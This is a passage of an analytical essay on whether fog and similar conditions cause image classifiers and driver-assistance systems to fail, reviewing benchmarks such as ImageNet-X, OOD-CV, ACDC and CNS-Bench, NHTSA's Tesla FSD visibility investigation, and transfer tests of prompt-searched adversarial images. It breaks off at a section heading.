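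ImageNet-A shows that a good classifier can misclassify ordinary photographs. It can't show whether fog is the cause, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose the pictures by whether a classifier got them wrong rather than by what was in them.

Suppose someone downloads 100,000 photographs, 1,000 of which show fog, and a classifier fails on 40 percent of the foggy ones and 10 percent of the others. If they keep only the failures, they have 400 photographs with fog and 9,900 without. Fog quadruples the failure rate but appears in just 3.9 percent of this collection, so a person looking through it would hardly notice the fog. To discover its effect, they would also need to know how many foggy photographs the classifier got right, but those were discarded.

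The same problem can also exaggerate an attribute's effect. If a third of the misclassified cats are on sofas, that may only mean that a third of all photographed cats are on sofas.

### Photographs with labelled conditions

The remedy is to label the conditions in all the photographs, including those that models get right. Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) did this for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs in *ImageNet-X*. Human annotators marked how each picture differed from typical pictures of its category, using sixteen factors such as pose, background, colour, size and lighting. The researchers could then compute an error ratio for each factor:

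error ratio = error rate on photographs with the factor / error rate on all photographs

If a model gets 20 percent of all photographs wrong and 30 percent of those with an unusual pose, the ratio for pose is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the factor is not associated with errors.

Idrissi and colleagues examined 2,200 models and found that they had similar weaknesses, whatever their architecture or training method. Mistakes were most strongly associated with unusual texture, an unusual subtype of the object and something blocking the view. Training techniques that helped with one factor could hurt with another. Heavy random cropping, for instance, made models worse at recognising small objects.

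Several of the words from the prompt search roughly match one of the sixteen factors. "Stretching" corresponds to pose, "green" to colour and "two" to multiple objects. "Foggy" has no match because the list doesn't include weather. An annotator might have marked a foggy picture as brighter than usual or as having an unusual background, but those labels also cover snowfields and studio walls. ImageNet-X can therefore help to judge the claim about stretching, but it provides almost no information about fog.

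The error ratio also can't separate factors that occur together. Animals in unusual poses may often be partly hidden, for example when asleep under a blanket. Pose would then have a high ratio even if the blanket caused all the errors.

*OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this by using test photographs that differ from the training set in only one of five respects: the object's shape, its pose, its texture, its surroundings or the weather. The weather group can include an ordinary car in bad weather, but not an oddly shaped one. Since everything else stays close to the training pictures, a higher error rate in that group can be attributed much more confidently to the weather.

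Zhao and colleagues found that some of these departures hurt models far more than others, and that which ones hurt most depended on the task. Weather may therefore matter more to a system that has to locate a car than to one that only has to name it. Methods meant to make models robust helped very little, and some made them worse. OOD-CV treats all weather as one group, so its error rate for weather is not specific to fog. Its ten categories are all vehicles or furniture, so it has no animals to compare with those of Zhu and colleagues.

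Such photographs are hard to collect in quantity. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) point out in *CNS-Bench* that someone has to find and annotate every picture, that each collection covers only some of the conditions a model will meet, and that it is hard to be sure the labelled conditions are separate. Hand-collected photographs also usually record only whether a condition is present, not how severe it is. Snow can be a light flurry or deep enough to bury the object, and a company that builds self-driving cars would want to know at what point its system fails. Dünkel and colleagues used generated images for this reason, and checked how realistic they were against the weather photographs in OOD-CV.

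For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove a camera along public roads and collected 4,006 images, split about equally between fog, rain, snow and night. They paired each image with one of the same place in normal conditions. This comes close to the comparison missing from the Google test, because researchers can test a model on the same street with and without fog. The match isn't perfect, since traffic and parked cars change between visits.

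Models tested on ACDC label each pixel, for example as road, pavement, car or person, rather than the whole image. The usual score is intersection over union. For cars, this is the number of pixels correctly labelled as car, divided by the number that belong to a car, are labelled as car, or both. If a car covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 800 of them plus 200 pixels of road, the score is 800/1,200, or 67 percent. Fog can therefore lower the score by blurring the edge of a car, even when the model correctly identifies it as a car.

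Networks trained on clear daytime streets did much worse in all four conditions, and worst at night. The fog images have no recorded visibility range, so a drop in score can't be tied to a particular fog density. ACDC also provides a useful mask that marks the parts of each image where the content is uncertain. Missing a lorry that has vanished into the fog is a different kind of mistake from overlooking one in plain view, and none of the error rates from Zhu and colleagues separates the two.

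### Tesla's cameras in fog, dust and glare

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes in poor visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay alert and take over when necessary. NHTSA wanted to know whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond properly, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla had changed.

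Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras to view the road. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system, software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras. The investigation focuses on this system.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA learned of some of the crashes only from Tesla's answers to the agency, and in those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

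Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which could provide the basis for a recall, according to a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the analysis was still open in mid-October and covered about 3.2 million vehicles. The article is about a later Tesla crash that nobody has tied to poor visibility.

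As evidence about fog, the nine crashes have much the same limits as ImageNet-A, since they entered the investigation because something went wrong. Nobody has counted the foggy journeys on which FSD worked, so its crash rate in fog can't be compared with its rate in clear air. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by vehicle model and by whether FSD or the driver was in control, but not by weather, so the data wouldn't yield a crash rate for fog. The count of crashes may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for similar cases.

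The investigation also groups fog with glare and airborne dust, and NHTSA's findings don't include how many of the nine crashes happened in fog. The distinction matters because these causes need different fixes. Glare overwhelms a camera with light from one direction. Tesla says a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates this problem. In fog, a more precise sensor might detect fainter contrast, but it can't recover light that never reached the lens.

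So the crashes are good evidence that a camera system on public roads can fail in poor visibility without warning its driver in time. They are weak evidence about how often this happens, and weaker still about fog.

### What a car has to do that a classifier doesn't

A classifier like ResNet-101 can't report that a picture is too murky to classify, and nothing happens if it is wrong. A driver-assistance system has to detect objects, identify them, predict where they are going, and react, which NHTSA calls object and event detection and response. The system can therefore fail without misclassifying anything, by detecting an object too late or not at all.

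NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect an object and the greatest distance at which it can classify one. It asked for both distances for clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with the visibility range or fog density where Tesla knows it.

The formula for fog shows why these distances matter. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 42 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might take to react to an alert. If it then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 55 metres to stop, which makes 97 metres in all. In fog with a visibility range of 100 metres, the share of light that gets through from an obstacle 97 metres away is

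exp(−3.912 × 97/100) ≈ 0.02

The obstacle keeps only 2 percent of its contrast at the distance where the driver needs to know about it. At 50 km/h the stopping distance falls to about 35 metres, and 26 percent of the contrast remains. A horse that fills the frame from five metres away keeps 82 percent in the same fog. Most of the loss comes from distance, so a classifier could pass every test on foggy horses and still be useless for stopping a fast car.

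A car has a big advantage because its cameras take many pictures every second. If a system missed an obstacle in 42 percent of frames, and the misses were independent, it would miss ten frames in a row only about once in 5,900 attempts. But successive frames show the same obstacle through the same fog, so a system that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The obstacle gets clearer as the car approaches, but it may not get clear enough in time.

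The car must also detect when poor visibility degrades its cameras' view and warn the driver. NHTSA defines the alleged defect as a failure to do this, so FSD could have the defect even if it recognized objects as well as fog allows. A standard classifier isn't required to detect degraded images. Its scores can serve as a crude measure of confidence, but the tests by Zhu and colleagues measure only whether the top label is right.

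Software that warns the driver of poor visibility, instead of trying to recognise cars in fog, can raise too many false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor during one minute of driving in every 1,000, and the software detects 95 percent of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1 percent of the others. In 100,000 minutes, it gives 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it, and a system that braked at each false alarm would create a new hazard. A manufacturer can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but then it misses more real fog.

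NHTSA is looking into how Tesla handled this trade-off. It has asked for counts of correct and false detections, and for the number of training examples that contain fog, glare or dust. It has also asked why Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It asked, too, about a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". He was replying to someone who said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

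### Fixed cameras and wet lenses

The software for a wildlife camera strapped to a tree is much more like the animal classifiers in the 2024 study. It usually has to name one animal in a still picture, and a wrong answer spoils a survey rather than causing a crash. The camera also stays outdoors for months in all weather.

Humidity can also affect such a camera's pictures in a way that the fog equation doesn't cover. When warm, damp air meets a cold lens, water condenses on the glass and blurs the whole picture. Unlike fog, condensation blurs a deer three metres away as badly as one at thirty metres, because the water is on the lens. The air itself may be clear, so a weather station's visibility reading wouldn't reveal the problem.

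NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that a vehicle's own equipment can handle, such as ordinary rain and darkness, because cars have wipers and headlights. Few trail cameras have a wiper, so condensation stays until it evaporates.

Classifiers can also fail when a fixed camera is in a new location, which is easy to confuse with failure caused by damp. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested classifiers on pictures from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. The classifiers did very well at the sites that had supplied their training pictures and much worse at new sites. A classifier that fails at a camera in a misty valley may therefore be failing because its training pictures included none from that valley.

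A fixed camera makes it easy to tell the two apart because its background hardly changes. Researchers could compare foggy and clear pictures of the same species from the same camera, taken at the same time of day and at similar distances. They would also have to count the animals that passed in fog without triggering the camera, perhaps with a second sensor, because there would be no pictures of them to classify.

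## Whether the failures carry over to other models and tasks

Nearly all the failure rates for generated pictures so far come from using Midjourney to make the pictures and ResNet-101 to label them. If the failures depended on that pairing, they would matter little to anyone who uses other software. Zhu and colleagues therefore changed the classifier, the generator and the task in separate tests. In 2026 a second group repeated the search with a different generator and tested the pictures on models that relate images to text.

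### The same pictures on other classifiers

Zhu and colleagues ran separate searches against ResNet, ViT and ConvNeXt-L and collected 100 Midjourney pictures from each search. ResNet and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, which build up a description of a picture from small groups of neighbouring pixels. ViT is a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and compares every patch with every other. Twelve classifiers then labelled the pictures, and the table shows how often ten of them were wrong.

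| Classifier tested | Pictures from the ResNet search | Pictures from the ViT search | Pictures from the ConvNeXt-L search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 97% | 84% | 79% |
| ViT | 91% | 95% | 88% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 91% | 88% | 77% |
| Swin-L | 88% | 92% | 80% |
| VGG | 89% | 93% | 82% |
| Inception v3 | 92% | 99% | 84% |
| DenseNet | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| MobileNet | 88% | 89% | 84% |
| EfficientNet | 91% | 96% | 72% |
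| SqueezeNet | 88% | 93% | 81% |

The other two, RegNet and AlexNet, mislabelled between 77 and 90 percent of the ResNet and ConvNeXt-L pictures. With 100 pictures per cell, a rate of 90 percent has a margin of error of about six points either way, so most of the small differences are not meaningful.

The failures occur across different designs. AlexNet (2012) and ConvNeXt (2022) both misclassified most of the pictures. But all twelve classifiers were trained on ImageNet, so their shared failures are much weaker evidence of a general problem than they would be if each had been trained on different data. ImageNet may contain too few pictures of animals in fog or wearing glasses.

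The pictures from the search aimed at ConvNeXt-L misled nine of the other eleven classifiers more often than they misled ConvNeXt-L itself. ConvNeXt-L also misclassified more of the pictures from the ResNet search (91 percent) than from its own (77 percent). A search that exploits one network's particular weaknesses should work best against that network. These searches seem instead to have found pictures that are hard for classifiers in general, and the ResNet search found harder ones.

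A picture can be hard for every classifier because fog or an odd pose hides what they rely on, or because the animal isn't in the picture. If pictures hold no information about the animal and the ten animals are equally common, a classifier choosing from ten names will be wrong nine times in ten, however it chooses. The eleven other classifiers were wrong on 89.5 percent of the ResNet pictures on average, almost exactly the 90 percent expected if the pictures showed no animal.

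I doubt most of the pictures were empty meadows. Volunteers rated pictures from a similar search 8.1 out of 10 for how much of the animal they contained. Inception v3 also got 99 of the 100 ViT pictures wrong. If the classifiers chose among ten animals, guessing should have got about ten right, so something in those pictures probably misled it. If they chose among ImageNet's 1,000 names, guessing would almost never be right, and an error rate of 90 percent would mean they recognised some of the animals. The main paper doesn't specify which list they used in this test.

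ResNet-101 mislabelled 29 to 37 percent of pictures generated from random words, but nobody reports this baseline for AlexNet or SqueezeNet. If AlexNet mislabelled, say, 60 percent of such pictures, the search would account for only 26 points of its 86 percent failure rate.

### Swin-L, ConvNeXt-L and the claim of adversarial training

Zhu and colleagues describe Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L as adversarially trained, and conclude that their attack also works against adversarial training. These two models did about as badly as the others on the ResNet pictures.

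Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are model designs that exist with both ordinary and adversarially trained weights. The 2024 study does not specify which it used. It cites the articles that introduced the two designs, neither of which is about adversarial training. In the transfer test, it shortens ConvNeXt-L to "CNXL" but attaches a reference to a page for ControlNetXL, an add-on for image generators with the same abbreviation. This is presumably a mistake, but it leaves the classifier unidentified.

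Suitable weights exist. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used adversarially trained versions of both designs from RobustBench, a public collection. Another possible source is *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which compares 55 ImageNet models, some of them adversarially trained. Zhu and colleagues may well have used weights like these. One way to check would be to run a gradient attack with a bound of 4/255 on their two classifiers. Ordinary networks classify almost no images correctly under a strong attack of this kind, whereas the adversarially trained ones in Bunzel's survey still got nearly half right on average.

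If the description is right, the result is unsurprising. In the earlier example of a piebald horse in fog, the brightness of the dark patches rose from 0.1 to 0.478, a change of about 96/255. That is 24 times the largest change the network is trained to ignore, which is 4/255. Hosseini and Poovendran had already found that such training gave almost no protection against large colour shifts.

ConvNeXt-L misclassified 77 percent of the pictures from the search aimed at it, while ResNet and ViT misclassified 97 and 95 percent from theirs. Adversarial training might explain the difference, or ConvNeXt-L might do better because it is a newer network. The search might also have missed much harder pictures by chance, since the ResNet pictures show that they were available.

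### The same prompts in other generators

Zhu and colleagues next tested the same prompts with different generators. They took 50 prompts from a search with Midjourney and 50 from a search with Stable Diffusion, and had seven generators make 200 pictures from each set. ResNet-101 labelled all the pictures, and the table shows the share it got wrong.

| Generator | Prompts found with Midjourney | Prompts found with Stable Diffusion |
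|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 93% | 57% |
| Stable Diffusion | 73% | 73% |
| DALL·E 2 | 78% | 58% |
| DALL·E 3 | 63% | 53% |
| Mysterious XL | 80% | 60% |
| DreamShaper XL | 90% | 80% |
| Real Cartoon XL | 80% | 80% |

This is better evidence that the content of the pictures matters. The two generators share only the wording of the prompts here, so a peculiarity in how Midjourney renders fur can't carry over to DALL·E 3.

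The effect carries over only partly. The Midjourney prompts' success rate fell from 93 percent to 63 percent on DALL·E 3. Each prompt produced four pictures, and if outcomes for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error on the 63 percent would be about nine points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Some drop was likely because the search had selected prompts that worked on Midjourney.

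DALL·E 3 gave the lowest failure rate with both sets of prompts. Perhaps it follows detailed prompts better, so fewer of its pictures leave out the animal. It might also draw thinner fog. The first explanation would mean that part of Midjourney's 93 percent came from pictures with no animal in them, while the second would support the claim that fog matters. Counting how many of each generator's pictures contain the animal, and how many contain fog, would help decide between the two explanations.

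None of the other six generators has a baseline with plain or random prompts. This matters a good deal for Real Cartoon XL, which, as its name suggests, makes cartoon-like pictures. ResNet-101 learned from photographs, so it might mislabel a fair number of Real Cartoon XL's horses even without fog or glasses. The three models with "XL" in their names also appear to be variants of Stable Diffusion, so the table's seven rows probably cover fewer than seven independent generators.

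The prompts also moved as complete sentences, so the harmful word could be a different one in each generator.

### Words found on animals, used on people

Zhu and colleagues applied words from the animal searches to a classifier of racial categories. They call this a zero-shot attack because they did no new search for this task. They wrote 30 prompts, such as "A black person wearing clothes is stretching on a foggy day", and used Midjourney to make 120 pictures from them. The classifier was a ViT that they had fine-tuned on FairFace, a collection of 108,501 face pictures sorted into seven groups: Black, White, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

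The classifier's answer differed from the word in the prompt for 53.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 25.0 percent for prompts with random words. If the control group also had 120 pictures, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 16 to 40 percentage points. Allowing for the similarity of the four pictures from each prompt widens it to roughly 12 to 45, which still excludes zero, so the words had some effect.

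It is harder to tell whether the classifier made more mistakes, because it isn't clear what a correct answer would be. Racial categories, unlike the category "cat", are social and have disputed boundaries, and one often can't tell from a face which of seven groups a person belongs to. One could at least ask the person in a photograph, but a generated picture doesn't show a real person, so the only evidence is the word in the prompt and viewers' judgments of the picture.

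Zhu and colleagues treat the word in the prompt as the right answer. If the prompt says "Latino", Midjourney draws a man whom most viewers would call White, and the classifier answers "White", the test records an error. An adversarial example is supposed to be one that a person would get right, but the main paper reports no check of how people would have labelled the pictures. Strictly, then, the 53.3 percent measures how often the generator and the classifier disagreed.

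Even the control error rate, 25 percent with random words, looks high. Zhu and colleagues report that all their fine-tuned classifiers were more than 98 percent accurate on their own datasets, so the control rate is over twelve times the error rate there. One likely reason is that FairFace consists of faces, and a picture of somebody exercising in a field may contain only a small one. If the researchers didn't crop the pictures to the face, the classifier would have had little facial detail to use in any weather.

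Zhu and colleagues suggest that the words carried over because some of them, such as "stretching" and "wearing clothes", apply to people as well as animals. This explanation works reasonably well for "stretching", because a person stretching may turn or tilt their head, or be far enough from the camera for their whole body to fit in the frame, all of which make a face harder to read.

The attribute "wearing clothes" carries over badly from animals to people. A dog in a jumper is unusual and has half its fur covered, but people in photographs nearly always wear clothes, so the phrase should hardly change the picture. If it makes an animal classifier fail because clothed animals are rare in the training pictures, that reason doesn't apply to people.

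Their explanation leaves out fog, which could mislead this classifier for a different reason. With the values used earlier for the piebald horse (A = 0.8 and t = 0.46), fog raises a skin brightness of 0.2 to 0.524 and one of 0.6 to 0.708. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.184, and dark skin changes most. A classifier that relied on skin tone would start to confuse groups in fog, but this would tell us little about why another classifier confuses horses with cows, because the same attribute can cause failures in two tasks for unrelated reasons.

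Zhu and colleagues also ran a full search against the race classifier and reached 89 percent. They raise a concern about fairness because social media companies use AI to moderate images. That concern would depend on whether errors are more common for some groups than others, but the main paper gives only totals.

### The 2026 audit of vision-language models

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, repeated the search with the same settings as the 2024 study but used Z-Image, an open-source generator. Their pictures misled the target classifier more than 84 percent of the time. The 2024 study, by a different group using a different generator, had almost the same success rate, so the method reproduces well.

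They then chose 100 pictures of each of the ten animals and tested vision-language models on them. The audit covers 22 models, though not every model took part in every task:

- four versions of CLIP, three of them from OpenAI;
- six versions of "robust CLIP", which other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarially altered images;
- four versions of SigLIP2, a more recent relative of CLIP with a different training objective and different data;
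- four versions of BLIP2, which connects an image encoder to a language model;
- four versions of PaLiGemma2, which does the same with a SigLIP encoder.

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with ten short texts, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a squirrel", and picking the closest match. It needs no training on the ten animals.

CLIP's accuracy on the searched pictures was almost certainly 38.25 percent. Jia and colleagues give this figure in brackets after saying that performance "drops significantly", so it could be read as a fall of 38.25 points. But their next sentence says that robust CLIP had "even lower accuracy" on two other collections, and gives 34.17 percent for ImageNet-A and 31.6 percent for photographs of objects with misleading words stuck on them.

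That is a poor score, but it is also the best evidence so far that many of the pictures do show the animal. If CLIP guessed among ten names whenever the animal was unrecognisable, it would still be right a tenth of the time. For the total to reach 38.25 percent, the share q of pictures with usable information must satisfy at least

q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.3825

which gives q ≈ 0.31. The original target classifier may have got up to 16 percent of the pictures right, so at least 15 percent or so showed an animal that CLIP could identify and the target classifier couldn't. These are minimum figures, and the true shares could be much higher. Jia and colleagues describe no check by people, so the maximum remains unknown.

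SigLIP2 did better than CLIP in nearly all the tests, and Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may be the reason. This is plausible, but SigLIP2 also has a different training objective and is about four years newer. Its results mean that failure on these pictures isn't inevitable, and that conclusions about CLIP, which dates from 2021, may not hold for later models.

The robust CLIP models did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of the tests. Their training is documented, unlike that of the two classifiers in the 2024 study. One of the two methods, FARE, trains the image encoder to give an altered picture nearly the same list of numbers that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one. The other, TeCoA, trains on ImageNet's labels. The audit is therefore much firmer evidence than the 2024 study that resistance to small pixel changes doesn't bring resistance to unusual scenes.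 It is weaker evidence that adversarial training causes the harm, because fine-tuning CLIP on a narrower set of pictures could damage it even without adversarial changes. Separating the two effects would require a version fine-tuned on the same pictures, unaltered.

It is also hard to say how far CLIP's accuracy fell. The audit's baseline pictures come from ImageNet, which consists of photographs in 1,000 categories, whereas the searched pictures are generated and show only ten animals. Choosing among ten names should be easier than choosing among 1,000, so the comparison probably understates the fall. Plain Z-Image pictures of the same animals would have been a better baseline.

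Jia and colleagues also tested segmentation and visual question answering. In segmentation, where a model marks which pixels belong to the animal, all the models did considerably worse on the pictures from the search, and SigLIP2 again did best. In visual question answering, where a model answers a question about the picture, accuracy fell throughout. SigLIP2's family was fairly stable, while the BLIP2 versions that use a language model called OPT lost a lot of accuracy.

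Other models supplied the reference answers in these two tasks. Grounded-Segment-Anything drew the outlines that were treated as correct, and GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers. If Grounded-Segment-Anything missed a sheep's legs in the mist, a model that found them would be marked down. The model families are also hard to compare directly, because each used a different system to turn the encoder's output into answers. CLIP's output went to a purpose-built question-answering network, and PaLiGemma2 stood in for SigLIP2. One of the OPT versions of BLIP2 also saw a few worked examples first, while the other BLIP2 versions saw none. The broad fall in performance is credible, but the ranking may partly reflect the systems attached to the encoders.

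In the classification tests, the pictures changed but the texts given to CLIP stayed the same. Language varied only in the prompts for Z-Image, which CLIP never received. The classification results therefore don't support Jia and colleagues' interpretation that CLIP's matching of images to text is vulnerable to "subtle linguistic variation".

Jia and colleagues' search could have tested whether "foggy" became common in the 2024 word counts by luck. The same word would be unlikely to come out on top again by chance with another generator, so a repeat with Z-Image would have been good evidence that "foggy" has an effect. But they publish no word counts, and their example prompt, "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", combines the winners from 2024. So neither study shows which single word transfers. There is good evidence that these pictures mislead other models, but the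 fog in them may have had no effect in any of the tests.

### Multimodal models of 2026

There appears to be no published test of the strongest 2026 multimodal models on pictures from a prompt search. The nearest work, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), applied 49 kinds of computed distortion, including fog, snow and rain, to the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first version tested 11 models with public weights. The conference version raises this to 15 and includes OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model in its line.

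On the more visual of the two question sets, heavy fog did less harm than turning the picture upside down. Only three of the 42 distortions with adjustable strength did more harm at their highest setting than turning the picture upside down, and all three blur, stretch or resample the image. Enlarging or warping a picture could lower scores by up to 34 points. Fog is therefore not an especially severe problem for these models, at least at the densities Saxena and colleagues chose.

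They also measured how well each model answered without seeing the picture. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, got 88.4 percent right with pictures and 40.2 percent without, a difference of 48.2 points. A distortion that lowers its score by ten points therefore removes about a fifth of the gain from having pictures. The audit by Jia and colleagues reports no such baseline for its questions about animals, and a question like "What is the cat wearing?" already identifies the animal.

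Testing current models on pictures found by search would take only about 1,000 images and one question for each. The test could also help identify the pictures of empty meadows, because a model that outputs sentences, unlike a classifier, can describe a picture as only grass and mist. People could then check those pictures first.

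## Generated images that vary one attribute

None of the tests on animals so far compares the same scene with and without fog. The ideal test would photograph a horse in clear air, then the same horse in the same pose from the same spot in fog. If c(x) is 1 when the classifier gets picture x right and 0 when it gets it wrong, the effect of fog over n such pairs is

effect = (1/n) Σ [c(clear picture i) − c(foggy picture i)]

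When two pictures of a horse differ in only one attribute, the things they share, such as the horse's breed or the fence behind it, can't explain a difference in a classifier's results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tests drone detectors this way, varying only the severity of the fog. It adds computed fog to existing footage, so each foggy frame has a clear counterpart that is otherwise identical. Computed fog includes only the effects that the fog equation describes. An image generator can also draw wet coats and glowing headlamps, but it gives researchers less control over what else changes.

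According to *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), a good edit must change only the chosen feature and produce an image that looks as if it belongs in the dataset. Repeated edits should also cover the range of forms the feature can take.

### Why two prompts aren't enough

Two prompts that differ in one phrase can produce images that differ in more than one attribute. A text-to-image model generates a new image for each prompt, and the extra words can change a horse's size, pose and surroundings even if both images start from the same random noise.

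In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a ResNet-50 got only 2 percent of the pictures right, mainly because the plates had no food on them. Stable Diffusion draws nearly all its plates empty, with or without grass, whereas ImageNet's plates usually have food on them. When Vendrow and colleagues generated plates that resembled ImageNet's, accuracy was 90 percent without grass and 75 percent with it. On empty plates without grass, accuracy was 6 percent. They confirmed the effect of the missing food by photographing real plates, with and without food, on a table and on grass.

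Grass lowered accuracy by 15 points, rather than to almost zero. A prompt for "a horse in fog" could introduce similar unrequested changes, such as a bare winter field or a more distant horse.

### How CNS-Bench thickens the fog

Dünkel and colleagues designed CNS-Bench to limit these side effects and make the fog adjustable. They used Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 100 ImageNet categories, about half of them animals.

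The first step comes from Vendrow and colleagues. For each category, a method called textual inversion finds a new "word", a list of numbers that replaces a name like "red fox" in the prompt. It adjusts only these numbers, not the generator, to minimise the generator's error in removing noise from ImageNet's photographs of red foxes. A ResNet-50 classified 74 percent of the resulting pictures correctly, compared with 68 percent of pictures made with the ordinary category names.

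Next, they trained an adapter for every pairing of a category and a shift, such as red fox and heavy fog. An adapter is a small set of numbers that a program adds to the generator's parameters:

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

Here θ stands for the original parameters, θ_LoRA for the adapter (LoRA is short for low-rank adaptation) and s for the scale, which sets how strongly the adapter acts. The training aims for

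p*(X | c) ∝ p(X | c) · p(X | c₊)^η

where c is "red fox", c₊ is "red fox in heavy fog" and η is a fixed weight. The product is large only for pictures that are probable under both descriptions, so the adapter should add fog and keep the fox. The 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 hours of GPU time to train.

Dünkel and colleagues then raised the scale from 0 to 2.5 in increments of 0.5, starting from the same random noise each time. This gives six pictures of what should be the same fox in thickening fog. They switched the adapter off for the first quarter of the noise-removal steps because the early steps settle a picture's layout. This mostly keeps the fox in the same place.

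The last step is to find the failure point, the lowest scale at which the classifier f gives a wrong answer:

failure point = min { s : f(X(s)) ≠ c }

If a classifier recognises the fox at 0, 0.5 and 1.0 but labels it "coyote" at 1.5, the failure point is 1.5, even if it labels the image at 2.0 correctly. The distribution of failure points can show patterns that average accuracy does not. In snow, the share of failures rose gradually, but in the cartoon series many classifiers failed abruptly around 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that these classifiers may have started to label the images "comic book", which is an ImageNet category.

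The benchmark covers 14 shifts. Six are weather or dirty air (heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm) and eight are styles, such as cartoons, tattoos and plush toys. Dünkel and colleagues generated 420,000 pictures, using 50 starting points for each adapter. They kept 192,168 after filtering and tested more than 40 classifiers on them.

The scale has no physical unit, so a setting of 2.0 doesn't correspond to any visibility range or mean twice as much fog as 1.0. A higher setting also doesn't always produce a stronger shift. When Dünkel and colleagues raised the scale by half a point, CLIP's score for how well the image matched the shift improved in only 73 percent of cases.

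The pairs also differ in more than fog. An adapter trained on "red fox in heavy fog" also learns what tends to appear in foggy pictures of foxes, perhaps including dim light and bare trees. Dünkel and colleagues partly wanted this, since these things accompany real fog too, but they acknowledge that one can't always attribute a failure to the intended shift alone. CNS-Bench therefore measures the effect of making a picture look like a typical foggy picture while keeping the layout roughly constant. This isolates the effect of fog much better than comparing the results of two Google searches, though not completely.

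### Generated fog and real fog

Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather images with the real photographs in OOD-CV, the collection of vehicles and furniture described earlier. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's 8,627 training photographs and generated the same ten kinds of object in snow, rain and fog. Accuracy stayed around 95 percent up to a scale of 1.5 and started to fall at 2.0, and fog reduced it the most. They suggest this is because fog can hide an object almost completely, while snow and rain mainly clutter the picture.

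This is better evidence about fog than the prompt search provides, because fog had its own adapter and the unshifted pictures show how the classifier performed without it. However, the flat stretch up to a scale of 1.5 may be partly due to pictures with hardly any fog in them. In a separate check on the main benchmark, people could clearly identify the shift in 24 percent of pictures at a scale of 1.0, 49 percent at 1.5, 76 percent at 2.0 and 84 percent at 2.5. Those figures aren't specific to fog, and the OOD-CV pictures used the adapter for more of the steps, so their fog may have appeared at lower scales.

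Fog's ranking as the most harmful of the three also depends on the scale. A setting of 2.5 is not necessarily as severe for fog as for rain. If the fog adapter changes images more at each setting, fog will look more harmful even if heavier rainstorms are just as bad on the road. The ranking may also not hold for animals.

The same network did much worse on the real photographs. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to sort OOD-CV's single weather group by type of weather, with a separate group for doubtful cases.

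| Weather, according to CLIP | Photographs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7% |

Fog has the lowest accuracy here too, at 62.5 percent, but that is 15 correct out of only 24 photographs. One more correct answer would have raised it to 66.7 percent, the same as the unclear group. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 43 to 79 percent, so 24 photographs are too few to tell whether accuracy is lower in real fog than in snow or rain.

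The gap of about 30 points between real and generated pictures matters more. Dünkel and colleagues attribute it to other difficulties in the photographs, such as noise, small image sizes and objects partly out of view. The results for the unclear group support this explanation. CLIP detected no definite snow, rain or fog in those pictures, yet the network did almost as badly on them as on the foggy ones, so something other than obvious weather must have caused many of the errors.

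The generated pictures may also be too easy. Generators tend to put a typical object in plain view, and a bus in Stable Diffusion's fog may be easier to recognise than one at the far end of a real street. Both explanations could be true, and accuracy on clear photographs of similar quality would help show how much each contributes. If that accuracy were also about 67 percent, weather would explain very little of the gap.

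### Pretraining and architecture

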